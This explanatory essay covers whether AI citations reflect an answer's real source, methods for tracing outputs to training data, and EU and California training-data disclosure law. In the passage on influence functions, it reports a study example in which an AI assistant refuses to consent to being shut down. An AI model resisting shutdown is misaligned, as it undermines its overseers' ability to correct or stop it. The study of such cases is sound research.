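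The citation is good enough for checking the dose. The nurse can open the guideline and see that it gives 4 grams, and the guideline's authority doesn't depend on how the model arrived at the figure. A document can confirm a claim wherever the claim came from, just as a witness can confirm a story that a detective heard from someone else. Abbas and colleagues disagree, arguing that a passage cannot confirm a claim it did not produce. But leaving out the citation, as Wallat and colleagues suggest, would deprive the nurse of useful evidence.

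The same citation is misleading as a record of where the answer came from. It suggests that the system reads the dose from the guideline and will follow the guideline when it changes. If the hospital lowers the limit to 3 grams, the model might still answer 4 grams and link to the new version. Abbas and colleagues created a similar situation by changing the dates in their passages. The four larger models kept the old date in 8% to 16% of cases, and nearly all of those answers still included a citation.

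A product could present the link as support for the answer and state separately whether the answer depended on the document. The second statement would need testing, because even the trained models got it wrong in about one case in six. The hospital could change the dose in a test copy of the guideline and see whether the system's answer changes too.

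## Tracing an answer back to training data

If a hospital's model takes a drug dose from its weights rather than from a document in the prompt, it learned the figure from texts in its training data. A nurse might want to know which texts those were and whether they are reliable. An author might also want to know whether a company trained the model on her book.

### Asking the model

The training algorithm adjusts a model's weights without storing an index that links facts to titles or web addresses, and each new batch of text changes the same weights again. The model therefore has no record to check when a user asks where it learned something or whether a certain book was in its training data.

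A model may correctly answer a question about its training data because its training text included articles about it, its developer trained it to give certain answers about itself, or the company that runs the product put facts about it in the prompt. If a model can recite long passages of a book, that is better evidence that the book was in its training data than the model's own statement, although the model may have learned the passages from quotations elsewhere.

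In March 2023, a user asked Bard, then Google's chatbot, where its dataset came from. Bard's reply, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, listed public sources such as Wikipedia, data from other companies, and Google's internal data, including Gmail. Google responded that Bard "is not trained on Gmail data" (Business Today, 2023). Google could consult its own records and Bard could not, so the denial is better evidence than Bard's reply. But Google also had an obvious reason to deny the claim, and outsiders could not check it.

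Models can be wrong even about which model they are. In December 2024, the researcher Lucas Beyer reported that DeepSeek-V3 had claimed to be ChatGPT in five of eight attempts. Neowin said the likely cause was ChatGPT-generated text in DeepSeek's training data. A false statement can be a clue to what a model learned from. The clue is weak because the web contains a lot of ChatGPT's output, and a developer can collect it without meaning to.

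### Three relations between a document and an output

A training document can be related to an output in three ways:

- It contains the same words.
- It supports the claim.
- Its removal from the training data would change the output.

The distinction between corroborative attribution, which identifies sources that support an answer, and contributive attribution, which identifies sources that influenced it, applies to training documents as well as retrieved ones. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that applications often need both.

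A document can contain the same text as a model's output, support what the output says, or influence the model to produce it, and any one of these can be true without the others. If thousands of web pages contain the model's sentence word for word, deleting one of them from the training data would probably not change the output. A quiz might list the sentence as one of three possible answers, which isn't evidence that the sentence is true. And if only one page states an obscure fact, the model's answer may come from that page even if the wording is different.

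Research on tracing answers sometimes confuses the texts that cause a model to state a fact with the texts that express it. *TRAK* (2023) describes fact tracing as finding the training examples that cause the model to state a fact, but the benchmark it uses scores methods on finding texts that express the fact. Such a benchmark favours keyword search, since texts about the same fact tend to share words. *NanoKnow* (2026) notes that BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, is a strong baseline for tracing outputs to training examples. That doesn't mean keyword search finds causes, and *NanoKnow* says that where in the training data a model learned a fact is still an open question.

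### Estimating the effect of removing one example

The direct way to test whether a document influenced an output is to remove it from the training data, retrain the model and compare the outputs. Doing this for every document is far too slow. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted an older statistical technique to estimate the effect of removing a document without retraining.

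Let z₁, …, zₙ be the training examples and θ the model's weights. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model predicts example z. Training looks for the weights θ̂ that minimise the average loss:

R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

Now give one example z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + ε L(z, θ). Each example already has a weight of 1/n in the average, so setting ε to −1/n removes z. The slope is zero at a minimum, so the new weights θ_ε satisfy

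∇R(θ_ε) + ε ∇L(z, θ_ε) = 0

where ∇ stands for the gradient, the slope with respect to each weight. Differentiating with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

H × (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Here H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves around θ̂. The estimate assumes that the weights keep changing at this rate until ε reaches −1/n:

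change in weights ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Multiplying this by the gradient of the loss on a particular output y gives the effect on that output:

change in loss on y ≈ (1/n) ∇L(y, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

A positive result means that removing z would make the output less likely, so z favoured it.

The simplest example is a model with a single weight, trained on the numbers 2, 4 and 9 with the loss ½(θ − z)². The weight that minimises the average loss is the mean, 5. For the number 9, the slope of the loss is 5 − 9 = −4, and the curvature H is 1. The estimated effect of removing 9 is therefore

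(1/3) × (−4) = −1.33

Removing 9 actually moves the mean from 5 to 3, a change of −2. The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature calculated with all three numbers. Without the 9, the total weight of the examples falls from 1 to 2/3 and the curvature falls with it, so the same pull moves the mean further.

For any set of n numbers, the true change is (θ̂ − z)/(n − 1) and the estimate is (θ̂ − z)/n. The estimate is therefore (n − 1)/n of the true change, which is 67% for three numbers, 99% for a hundred and almost 100% for a million.

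Koh and Liang checked the method on a simple classifier of handwritten digits with 55,000 training images. They chose a test image it had misclassified, then retrained the classifier without each of the 500 most influential training images in turn. The actual changes in loss closely matched the estimates.

They also showed that influence differs from similarity. In a classifier that distinguished 1s from 7s, one training image of a 7 made the model less confident that a test image was a 7. The two images had the same label, but the model treated them as very different. A search for similar images would have missed this effect.

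### Why duplicates can receive no credit

Even a perfect estimate of how removing a training example would change a model's answer can miss that example's influence if the answer is overdetermined, meaning that other examples are enough to produce it. If the training data contain the number 9 twice among smaller numbers, removing one 9 changes the answer of a model that reports the mean but not of one that reports the largest number.

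| Training data | Mean | Largest number |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 9, 9 | 6 | 9 |
| 2, 4, 9 | 5 | 9 |
| 2, 4 | 3 | 4 |

If a dataset contains two 9s and its next largest number is 4, removing one 9 lowers the mean, so the removal test gives each 9 some credit for the mean. But removing one 9 doesn't change the largest number, because the other 9 remains. The test therefore gives neither 9 any credit for the largest number, although removing both would change it to 4.

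A fact behaves like the largest number in a set if a language model learns it fully from one copy, and more like the mean if each copy makes it a little more likely. *NanoKnow* reports that models have more trouble recalling facts that are rare in their training data, so extra copies seem to help. But if thousands of pages give the dose of a common drug, removing any one of them would hardly change the model's answer, so each page would get almost no credit even though together they are the source.

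Data Shapley values apply SHAP's averaging to training examples and would give the two 9s equal credit. But calculating them exactly requires training the model on every possible subset of the data.

### Influence functions on language models

The derivation assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped with a single minimum and that training has reached it. A large network's loss has many minima, and training usually stops before reaching one. For a model with a billion weights, the Hessian has a billion times a billion entries, which makes it far too large to store or invert. Koh and Liang avoided building it by approximating its effect in many small steps, but each step takes a lot of computation for a large model. The method also requires computing a gradient for every training text that might have mattered.

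In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) scaled the method to models with up to 52 billion weights, compared with at most 300 million in earlier work. They used an approximation of the Hessian that takes less computation, shared the gradient computations among dozens of questions, and used keywords to narrow down the candidate texts. Even so, they covered only some of the network's weights and a fraction of the training data, so they probably missed texts with more influence than those they found.

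In one example, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the 20 most influential texts shared wording with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-weight model, the most influential text was a science fiction scene in which a ship's computer called Hal pleads with the crew to stay. Another influential text described a man struggling to survive in a desert.

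The experiment doesn't establish that the model got the idea from Hal. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that, for neural networks, influence functions are poor estimates of the effect of actually removing a text from the training data. The estimates approximate a more limited change close to the trained weights, and the researchers tested them against that change. They also found that influence was spread over many texts, so removing the Hal scene alone would probably have made little difference. In addition, the reply came from an assistant that had received further training, but the calculation covered only the model before that training.

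They also found that a text's influence dropped almost to zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order from those in the output. A page that names an author and then her book might therefore fully support an answer that names the book first, yet have almost no influence on it.

### Matching an answer to training text

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo models, so anyone can search it for a model's words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this. For one of the models, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, and it takes 4.5 seconds on average for an answer of about 450 tokens.

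The tool is fast because its index lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that follows. Finding a phrase is then like finding a word in a dictionary. The search has four main steps:

1. From each position in the answer, find the longest passage that appears word for word in the training data, and drop any that lie inside a longer one.
2. Keep the passages that are longest and contain the rarest words, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
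3. Fetch up to ten documents for each passage.
4. Rank the documents by how well their words match the question and answer.

In one example, OLMo writes "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool finds the same words in the training data. The user can open the original web page and judge whether it is reliable. In another, a calculation that OLMo used to solve a mathematics problem appears word for word in the training data. OLMo may have memorised the calculation, but it could also have written the same line by working it out afresh.

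Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the output, or as evidence or citations for it. The tool shows only that the wording matches. The reader has to check whether a document supports the claim, and finding out whether it caused the output would take a removal test.

Exact matching also misses sources that the model has paraphrased. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and other items. Each new name interrupts a match, leaving short fragments that many documents share. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below another method at ranking the true source highly. It did better on snippets of seven tokens, which seldom contained a changed name.

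A company can run such a search on its own models, but outsiders need access to the full training data.

### Tracing invented facts

Researchers can test source-tracing methods on facts that a model could have learned from only a few known documents. For *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) created 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about people, places and things that don't exist. They trained nine open models, with one to eight billion weights, on these articles and variants of them, then asked the models questions about the articles. Each tracing method had to find the right article from the model's answer, sometimes with the question as well.

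The researchers added decoys so that methods could not succeed by matching names or topics. Each decoy kept an article's subject and much of its wording but removed or changed the facts that the questions were about. The researchers also asked each question in several forms. The table shows how often the ten highest-ranked documents included the right article or a rewrite with the same facts. The text-search figures use the best of eleven methods for each model and form of question.

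| Form of the question | Best text-search method | New trained method |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| Many words replaced according to a key | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| Indirect | 12.0% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 52.2% |

The new method is a small network trained to score true sources above decoys. Li and colleagues tested it on articles whose questions were not used in training. It was clearly better than text search, but for indirect questions the right article was missing from its top ten more than 80% of the time.

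A second method combined text search with the model's internal activity and averaged 42.3%. Text similarity accounted for about 96% of the gain from combining the two, so internal activity usually added little. Internal activity helped most when many of the question's words had been replaced.

Li and colleagues caution that a high-ranked document is evidence of support, "not a definitive causal claim about model training or generation". In their experiment, for example, the models were trained on both original documents and rewritten versions, so an answer could have come from either, and the test accepts both. To find the cause, the researchers would have to remove versions and retrain the models.

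The task is also easier than tracing an ordinary answer. There are thousands of candidate sources rather than billions, and the researchers trained the new method on answers whose sources they already knew. Such examples are hard to obtain for ordinary training data.

### Teaching a model to name its sources

Methods that look for sources after training work on existing models but give only probabilities. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts them with methods that mark the data beforehand, which can identify a source more definitely but require changes to training.

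Source-aware training is a method of this kind. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, argue that models cite unreliably because standard training takes no account of attribution. They generated 100,000 documents with facts about invented people and gave each document an identifier made from the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". The training had two stages:

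1. A model with 1.1 billion weights learned to predict the documents with their identifiers included.
2. It practised answering questions and naming the right identifier, using only half of the documents.

The researchers then asked about the other half. When the model answered correctly, its first choice of identifier was right 47.3% of the time. The software let it choose only existing identifiers.

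This result required repeating the identifier after every sentence. When it appeared only once, at the beginning or end of the document, the model did poorly, probably because it linked the identifier to the whole document rather than to individual facts. Repeating the identifier added about 80% more training tokens and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. An alternative with less overhead was to put the identifier at the end and train the model to recite the rest of the document before giving the identifier.

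Because the people were invented and each fact belonged to one document, a correct identifier showed which document the model had learned the fact from. This is less clear-cut with real documents. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used Wikipedia, ordinary web pages, scientific papers and a set of invented documents, with titles as identifiers. Adding the title to the end of each text was not enough, so the researchers generated extra text to train the model in both directions, from a title to its facts and from facts to their title.

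On questions about scientific papers, the share of correct citations from a model with seven billion weights rose from 2.4% to 32.6%, while its accuracy barely changed, from 65.7% to 66.6%. Knowing a fact and being able to name its source are therefore separate skills. GPT-4.1 scored 93% for accuracy on the same questions, but none of its citations were correct. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the researchers could not restrict GPT-4.1's citations to the list of titles. On Wikipedia questions, 23% of its citations were correct, probably because a Wikipedia title is often the name of the subject.

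On the invented documents, about 40% of the trained models' citations were correct even when many other titles resembled the answer more closely than the true one, so the models were not merely guessing titles that sounded right. However, the method needs a lot of generated text, which here was seven times as long as the original documents.

Khalifa and colleagues consider a model's citations of its training documents more faithful than links to retrieved documents, because the model produces them from its own weights. But with real documents, a correct title may not name the document that taught the model the fact. The model may have learned the fact from one page early in training and the title of another page with the same fact later. Huang and colleagues checked whether the cited document supported the answer or matched the reference, but neither check shows that removing the document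 from the training data would have changed the answer.

In *Data Citation for Large Language Models* (August 2026), Silvello argues that citing training data remains an unsolved problem. He writes that a dataset is "lost to citation" once a model has absorbed it into its weights. Influence functions and data Shapley values require a lot of computation and produce approximate scores, not references. A proper citation would list the items that shaped an output, with a weight for each, but nobody has found a rigorous and efficient way to do this for models trained on trillions of tokens. Databases raise the further question of whether to cite a table, a column or a single row.

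*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) proposes judging data attribution methods by how well they help developers decide what to train on. This use doesn't require a citation for every answer, and it wouldn't help a data creator who wants credit.

Silvello thinks citing training data is realistic only for open models with documented training data. An author can search OLMo's data for passages from her book. A match would show that the data includes the text, but not that the text affected any answer. If a developer keeps its data secret, she has to rely on what it discloses.

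## What developers disclose about their training data

The European Union and California now require developers to publish summaries of their training data, though Elon Musk's company xAI is trying to block California's law in court. An author who cannot search a developer's training data has to rely on the summary, and nobody outside the company can check whether it matches the data while the data stay secret.

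### The argument for disclosure

A model's outputs depend on its training data as a whole, even if removing a single page would rarely change them. For example, a model trained on no Icelandic text could not write Icelandic.

If a model's outputs depend on its training data, outsiders who know the data can test claims about the model. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, argue that copyright holders need to know what is in the data to check whether companies have respected their wishes, and privacy watchdogs need to know to find out whether companies have used sensitive data. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, report that researchers found child sexual abuse material in a widely used dataset behind one of the first popular image generators, and that they found it only because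 they could look inside the dataset.

Whitmer and Rashkovich defend California's law and compare the summary it requires to an ingredient label. Their argument assumes that the summary is detailed enough for outsiders to test something with it, but their example doesn't support this. The researchers in that example found abuse material by examining the dataset itself. A summary describing the dataset as images from the public web would have been accurate but would not have revealed the material.

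Readers could still use a summary to answer broader questions. Jesus Bernal, the federal judge who refused to suspend California's law, gave the example of a consumer who wants to know whether a developer trained a model on certain medical or scientific data. A hospital choosing between two models might find this information useful. How many such questions readers can answer from a summary depends on what the law requires and what developers write.

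### The EU template

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the model's training content. Providers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning, and all data, copyrighted or not. It has sections for general information about the model, a list of data sources, and processing steps that affect people's rights, such as the removal of illegal content.

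The required detail depends on the source.

| Source | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Which datasets it used |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Limited information, since the rights holders already know about the deal |
| Other private datasets | The name if it is publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Web pages | The crawlers (programs that collect pages), the collection period, the types of content and a list of the main domains |
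| Data from users | The kinds of data and the products they came from |
| Synthetic data, which AI models generate | The names of the general-purpose models that generated them, if those are on the market, or a description of any others |

The list of domains (site names such as example.com) is the most specific part of the form. It must include the top 10% of the domains that the provider scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, small companies need list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A large provider that scraped a million domains could leave 900,000 of them off the list. The Commission recommends but does not require that providers tell rights holders on request whether they used content from an unlisted domain.

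Providers don't have to list individual works or give the proportions of their sources. For quantities, they only have to report the total amount of each kind of content, such as text or images, in one of three very broad ranges. A provider that trained mostly on news and one that trained mostly on forum posts might therefore publish lists of sources that look the same. The Commission's reason is that the AI Act calls for a summary that is comprehensive without being "technically detailed" and that takes account of trade secrets.

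The mandatory parts of the form also leave out documents that a system retrieves while answering, unless the model learns from them. The Commission acknowledges that these documents may significantly influence the output, and lets providers describe them voluntarily. If a hospital's AI system takes a drug dose from a guideline in the prompt, the model's provider does not have to mention the guideline in its summary.

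Providers must fill in the form accurately and in good faith. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can verify that the form is filled in correctly and demand documents if it doubts a summary, but it will not check whether a provider used a particular work. An omission could easily go unnoticed if the office does not demand documents.

### Deadlines and enforcement in the EU

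The EU requirement to publish a summary of training data has applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models that go on the EU market after that date must publish the summary by the time of release. If they train the model on new data, they must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027. These providers may leave gaps if the information is unavailable or would take disproportionate effort to retrieve, but they must identify and justify the gaps. The requirement also covers open models. A company that modifies someone else's model enough to become a provider must name the original model and describe only the data it added.

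The Commission could not enforce any of this for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it can request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some questions concerned safety and security, and others concerned copyright and training data. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the questions on copyright and training data went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part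 in informal talks with the AI Office. The AI Office told these companies to provide the summaries and explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. A company that ignores such a request or answers it falsely risks a fine.

The number of companies asked about training data is uncertain, because Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) gives "more than thirty" as the total for both subjects. The Commission has not named the companies, but Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that they are in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission was still reviewing the replies in October, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which adds that a request does not establish that a company has broken the law.

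### California's AB 2013

California's law, known as AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems, which produce text, images or other content, to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites. Reason's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the twelve topics that the summary must cover:

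1. The sources or owners of the datasets
2. How the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. The number of data points, which may be a range or an estimate
4. The types of data points
5. Whether the datasets include anything under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
6. Whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. Whether they include personal information
8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information
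9. Whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why
10. When the developer collected the data, and whether collection continues
11. When it first used the datasets
12. Whether it used synthetic data

AB 2013 does not define "high-level summary", and its list of topics is not exhaustive. A developer can address several of the topics with a yes or no. For a model trained on web text, the answer "yes, the data include copyrighted works" is almost certainly true, because copyright covers most recent writing, so an individual writer learns very little from it. The law also doesn't expressly require a list of web domains, which is the EU's most specific requirement.

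Popular AI (2026) explains in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that California's law covers systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones, with no exemption for small companies and no general exemption for open models. It exempts systems used only for security, flying aircraft, or national defence. Developers must publish a summary before releasing a new system or a substantial update, which can include retraining or fine-tuning.

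AB 2013 contains no penalties of its own. California's attorney general would have to enforce it through the state's Unfair Competition Law, a general law on business practices, and decide how vague a summary can be before it breaks the law.

### Trade secrets and the risk of lawsuits

xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, sued the attorney general, Rob Bonta, in December 2025. It claimed that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. Finding good data takes time and money, and xAI says that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. It argues that forcing it to give up this advantage without payment violates the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the government to take property without compensation.

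On 4 March 2026, Judge Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case proceeds. He accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had made only general claims about its own. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* notes that the company gave no proof of unique datasets, specific dataset sizes or special processes that would stop being trade secrets if disclosed. If xAI loses a trade secret because of the law, it can sue for compensation.

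Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have posted summaries without apparent difficulty, so xAI would have to explain why its situation differs. But a company can describe its data so broadly that it reveals nothing sensitive, so the existence of these summaries doesn't show that an informative one would be harmless. California tells the court that the law requires only high-level descriptions. More general descriptions pose less risk to trade secrets but also give the public less information.

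The EU template is meant to limit the conflict by requiring less disclosure about licensed and private datasets than about public ones. Rivals can already download the public datasets, so naming them reveals little. But outsiders learn least about the licensed and private data, which they have no other way to examine.

Developers also have a legal reason to say little about their data. Orr (2026) observes in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that copyright lawsuits against AI companies have rewarded secrecy. A company that names a collection of pirated books in its training data summary could give its opponents evidence. Providing such evidence is partly the purpose of the summaries in the EU, where the AI Act says they should help copyright holders enforce their rights. But the company facing the lawsuits writes the summary, and a reader can't tell whether an entry is vague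 because the writer had little space or because the company had something to hide.

### Compelled speech

xAI's other main objection is that California is forcing it to speak. The First Amendment protects people and companies from this as well as from censorship, but the strength of the protection depends on the kind of speech. The judges have three tests to choose from.

| Test | What the law must satisfy |
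|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | It serves a compelling interest and fits that purpose tightly |
| Intermediate scrutiny | It directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| The relaxed test for factual disclosures | The required facts are uncontroversial, and the requirement is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome |

xAI wants strict scrutiny. It also argued that California was indirectly trying to influence the viewpoints its models express. Bernal found nothing in the law to suggest this. xAI had quoted a phrase about "implicit and explicit biases", but the phrase came from a trade union federation that supported the law, not from the law or its authors.

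California calls the summaries "classic commercial speech" because they help people choose between products, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports the state. In its brief, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that give buyers accurate information about a product, and that California's law doesn't seem to burden xAI's speech unduly.

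Bernal agreed that the summaries were probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could make useful judgements from information about a model's data. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, because evidence might show that high-level summaries are of limited use for important decisions. Whether the law is constitutional therefore depends partly on how useful the summaries are.

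xAI took up this point in its appeal. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), it argued that Bernal had recognised "consumer curiosity" as an insufficient reason for the law, and had then refused the injunction because California might find a better one later. The state replies that summaries also help people compare systems and work out where their biases and limitations come from.

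xAI further complains that the law is too vague to follow. Bernal conceded that the term "high-level summary" is "not the picture of clarity", but thought that the twelve topics explain it well enough. xAI questioned the meaning of "dataset", a word it had used without difficulty throughout its own complaint. He left open whether the law treats data for "training" differently from data for "development".

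The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, heard the case on 18 November 2026. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's challenge and cited the court's recent decisions to uphold disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Judge Danielle Forrest also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November.

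The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now. Bernal has paused the main case until the Ninth Circuit decides, and developers still have to publish their summaries in the meantime. LawAI warns that if the court accepted xAI's view of the First Amendment, many other disclosure requirements for AI companies would be open to challenge, including those in New York's RAISE Act and in SB 53, another California law.

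### What developers have published

In Mozilla-supported research published in March 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues developed a way to grade summaries under the AI Act. They found only five to grade, mostly from developers of open models. The summary for Apertus, a model by the group Swiss AI, received the top grade throughout. Hugging Face's summary for SmolLM also passed comfortably. Microsoft's summary for Phi was the only one to fail.

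None of the five came from the companies behind the leading models. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summary in the required form, although some companies had included a paragraph or two about training data in other documents. Blankvoort and colleagues suspect that the companies were taking advantage of the year in which the Commission couldn't enforce the duty. The later deadline for older models doesn't apply to models that a company has released in the EU since August 2025.

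Blankvoort and colleagues conclude that if small teams can write a good summary, rich companies can too. They are right about the effort, but a developer that sells access to a secret model has more to lose by describing its data than one that already gives its model away. The grades also measure a summary's quality, and a detailed summary can still be false. Checking its accuracy would require access to the data, which the public has for the OLMo models.

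The leading companies have published more in California. Popular AI and Orr describe OpenAI's disclosure, which sorts the data for its systems into a few broad groups. The table compares it with what the EU template requires on the same subjects.

| Subject | OpenAI's disclosure in California | What the EU template requires |
|---|---|---|
| Web data | Publicly available internet sources | The names of the crawlers and the top 10% of domains |
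| Licensed data | Data from partners and other third parties | Limited information |
| User data | Information from users | The products it came from and the kinds of data |
| Synthetic data | OpenAI used them | Which models generated them |
| Collection period | From around 2018 | The period of web collection |

Orr adds that OpenAI does not explicitly state in the disclosure whether the data includes a given copyright holder's property or whether the company captured private information. The groups of data cover OpenAI's systems together, so readers also can't tell which data went into a particular model. According to Popular AI, xAI lists similarly broad groups in its disclosure, including public internet data and material from third parties. xAI published that disclosure under the same law it is asking the courts to block, although California could still demand more detail.

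Mondaq describes the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic as compliant with AB 2013. Orr calls the early summaries broad and vague "at best" and likens them to "transparency theater", a phrase he takes from the legal scholar Evelyn Douek. Both could be right, since a law that requires only a high-level summary may permit a vague one. Orr also cites Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how open AI developers are. In December 2025, it found that the composition of training data, particularly how developers acquired the data, was still among the things they disclosed least.

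The main change since March is in enforcement. At the end of August, the Commission was asking dozens of companies for summaries that they should already have published or might soon have to publish. It asked only companies that had stayed out of informal talks with the AI Office, so a developer in those talks would not have received a request even if it had no summary. The requests therefore show that missing summaries were still common, but not which leading developers had published one.

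### What an illustrator could learn

Suppose an illustrator has posted a drawing on her own small website and on a large image-sharing platform, and wants to know whether a company trained its model on it. Popular AI points out that in California, a developer's summary of its training data might give her a source and a collection period to investigate, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

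She would learn more from a summary that follows the EU template. The platform would probably be on the list of domains, because the list ranks sites by how much content the provider took from them. But the platform's presence on the list would not show that the provider took her drawing. If the platform hosts 500 million images and the provider used 50 million of them, chosen at random, there is a 10% chance that her drawing is among them. If the provider used 450 million, the chance is 90%. The platform's entry on the list could be identical in both cases.

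Her own website would probably be too small for the list, so she would learn almost nothing from its absence. Even if the provider had skipped both sites, it could have found a copy of the drawing elsewhere or bought one in a private dataset. She could ask the provider, but it doesn't have to answer unless a court orders it to.

A summary is more useful for ruling things out. If the provider used no images, or stopped collecting data before she published the drawing, an accurate summary is enough to show that her drawing wasn't included. If the summary names a public dataset, she can also search that dataset for her drawing. Finding it there would be much stronger evidence than the summary, although the provider might still have removed it before training.

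An illustrator who wants payment needs more than evidence that a company probably used her platform. In March 2026, the European Parliament passed a resolution on copyright and generative AI. According to the European Commission's reply (2026), Parliament considers existing EU rules insufficient to govern the licensing of copyrighted material for these systems.

### What a user could learn about an answer

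A summary is even less useful for explaining why a model gave a particular answer. If a nurse asks a model for the maximum dose of a drug, the summary is the same whether the model gives the right dose or ten times as much, and it doesn't identify the texts from which the model learned the figure. Even a complete list of the training texts wouldn't identify them, because tracing a single output to data requires removal tests or estimates of their results.

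Some facts about the data can still explain a general pattern. If the provider stopped collecting data in 2024, that would explain why the model lacks information about a guideline from 2025. If a chatbot identifies itself as ChatGPT, as DeepSeek-V3 did, the entry on synthetic data might show that the provider trained it on the output of an OpenAI model. That entry would probably not cover ChatGPT text that the provider had unknowingly scraped from the web, so the misidentification could remain unexplained.

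The template also makes some statements more reliable. In 2023, Bard generated a claim that its training data included Gmail, and the public had only Google's denial as evidence against it. A provider must now disclose in its summary whether it trained the model on data from people's use of its products. The company still reports on itself, but it risks a fine for a false summary, so it has more reason to be truthful than when it replies to journalists.

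A summary of a model's training data does not show a customer who has been refused a loan how the lender used her own data. The summary could be accurate without mentioning that the lender's prompt contained her postcode. The separate right to an explanation of an automated decision concerns that use of her data.

### The choices behind a dataset

Orr argues that the laws require the wrong kind of disclosure, because even a complete description of what is in a dataset tells people little about why it is there or how they could challenge its inclusion. Developers build datasets by trial and error, and early decisions affect everything that follows. The documentation they write afterwards presents this process as a tidy sequence of steps and hides the points at which they could have decided differently.

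Web crawlers are Orr's clearest example. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own, but outsiders don't know how the crawlers find new pages or which pages they collect first. Orr cites research showing that such decisions can result in too many older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. A list of domains would show the result of these decisions, at least for the larger sites, but not the rule that produced it.

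Filtering raises the same problem. A developer might remove every page that contains certain sexual words and so lose many pages about breast cancer. AB 2013 requires the developer to disclose whether it cleaned the data and why. It could truthfully answer "We removed explicit material," but a patient who got poor advice about breast cancer would not learn from this that the filter might have caused it. Someone would need the list of words or a sample of the deleted pages to find that out.

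The researchers who found abuse material in an image dataset did not need to know why anyone had included it, and a copyright holder can object to the use of her work whatever the developer's reasons. Orr therefore goes too far if he means that a dataset's contents matter little without the reasons for including them. His criticism is strongest where the harm comes from what a developer left out, because a list of contents does not show the pages that a filter deleted.

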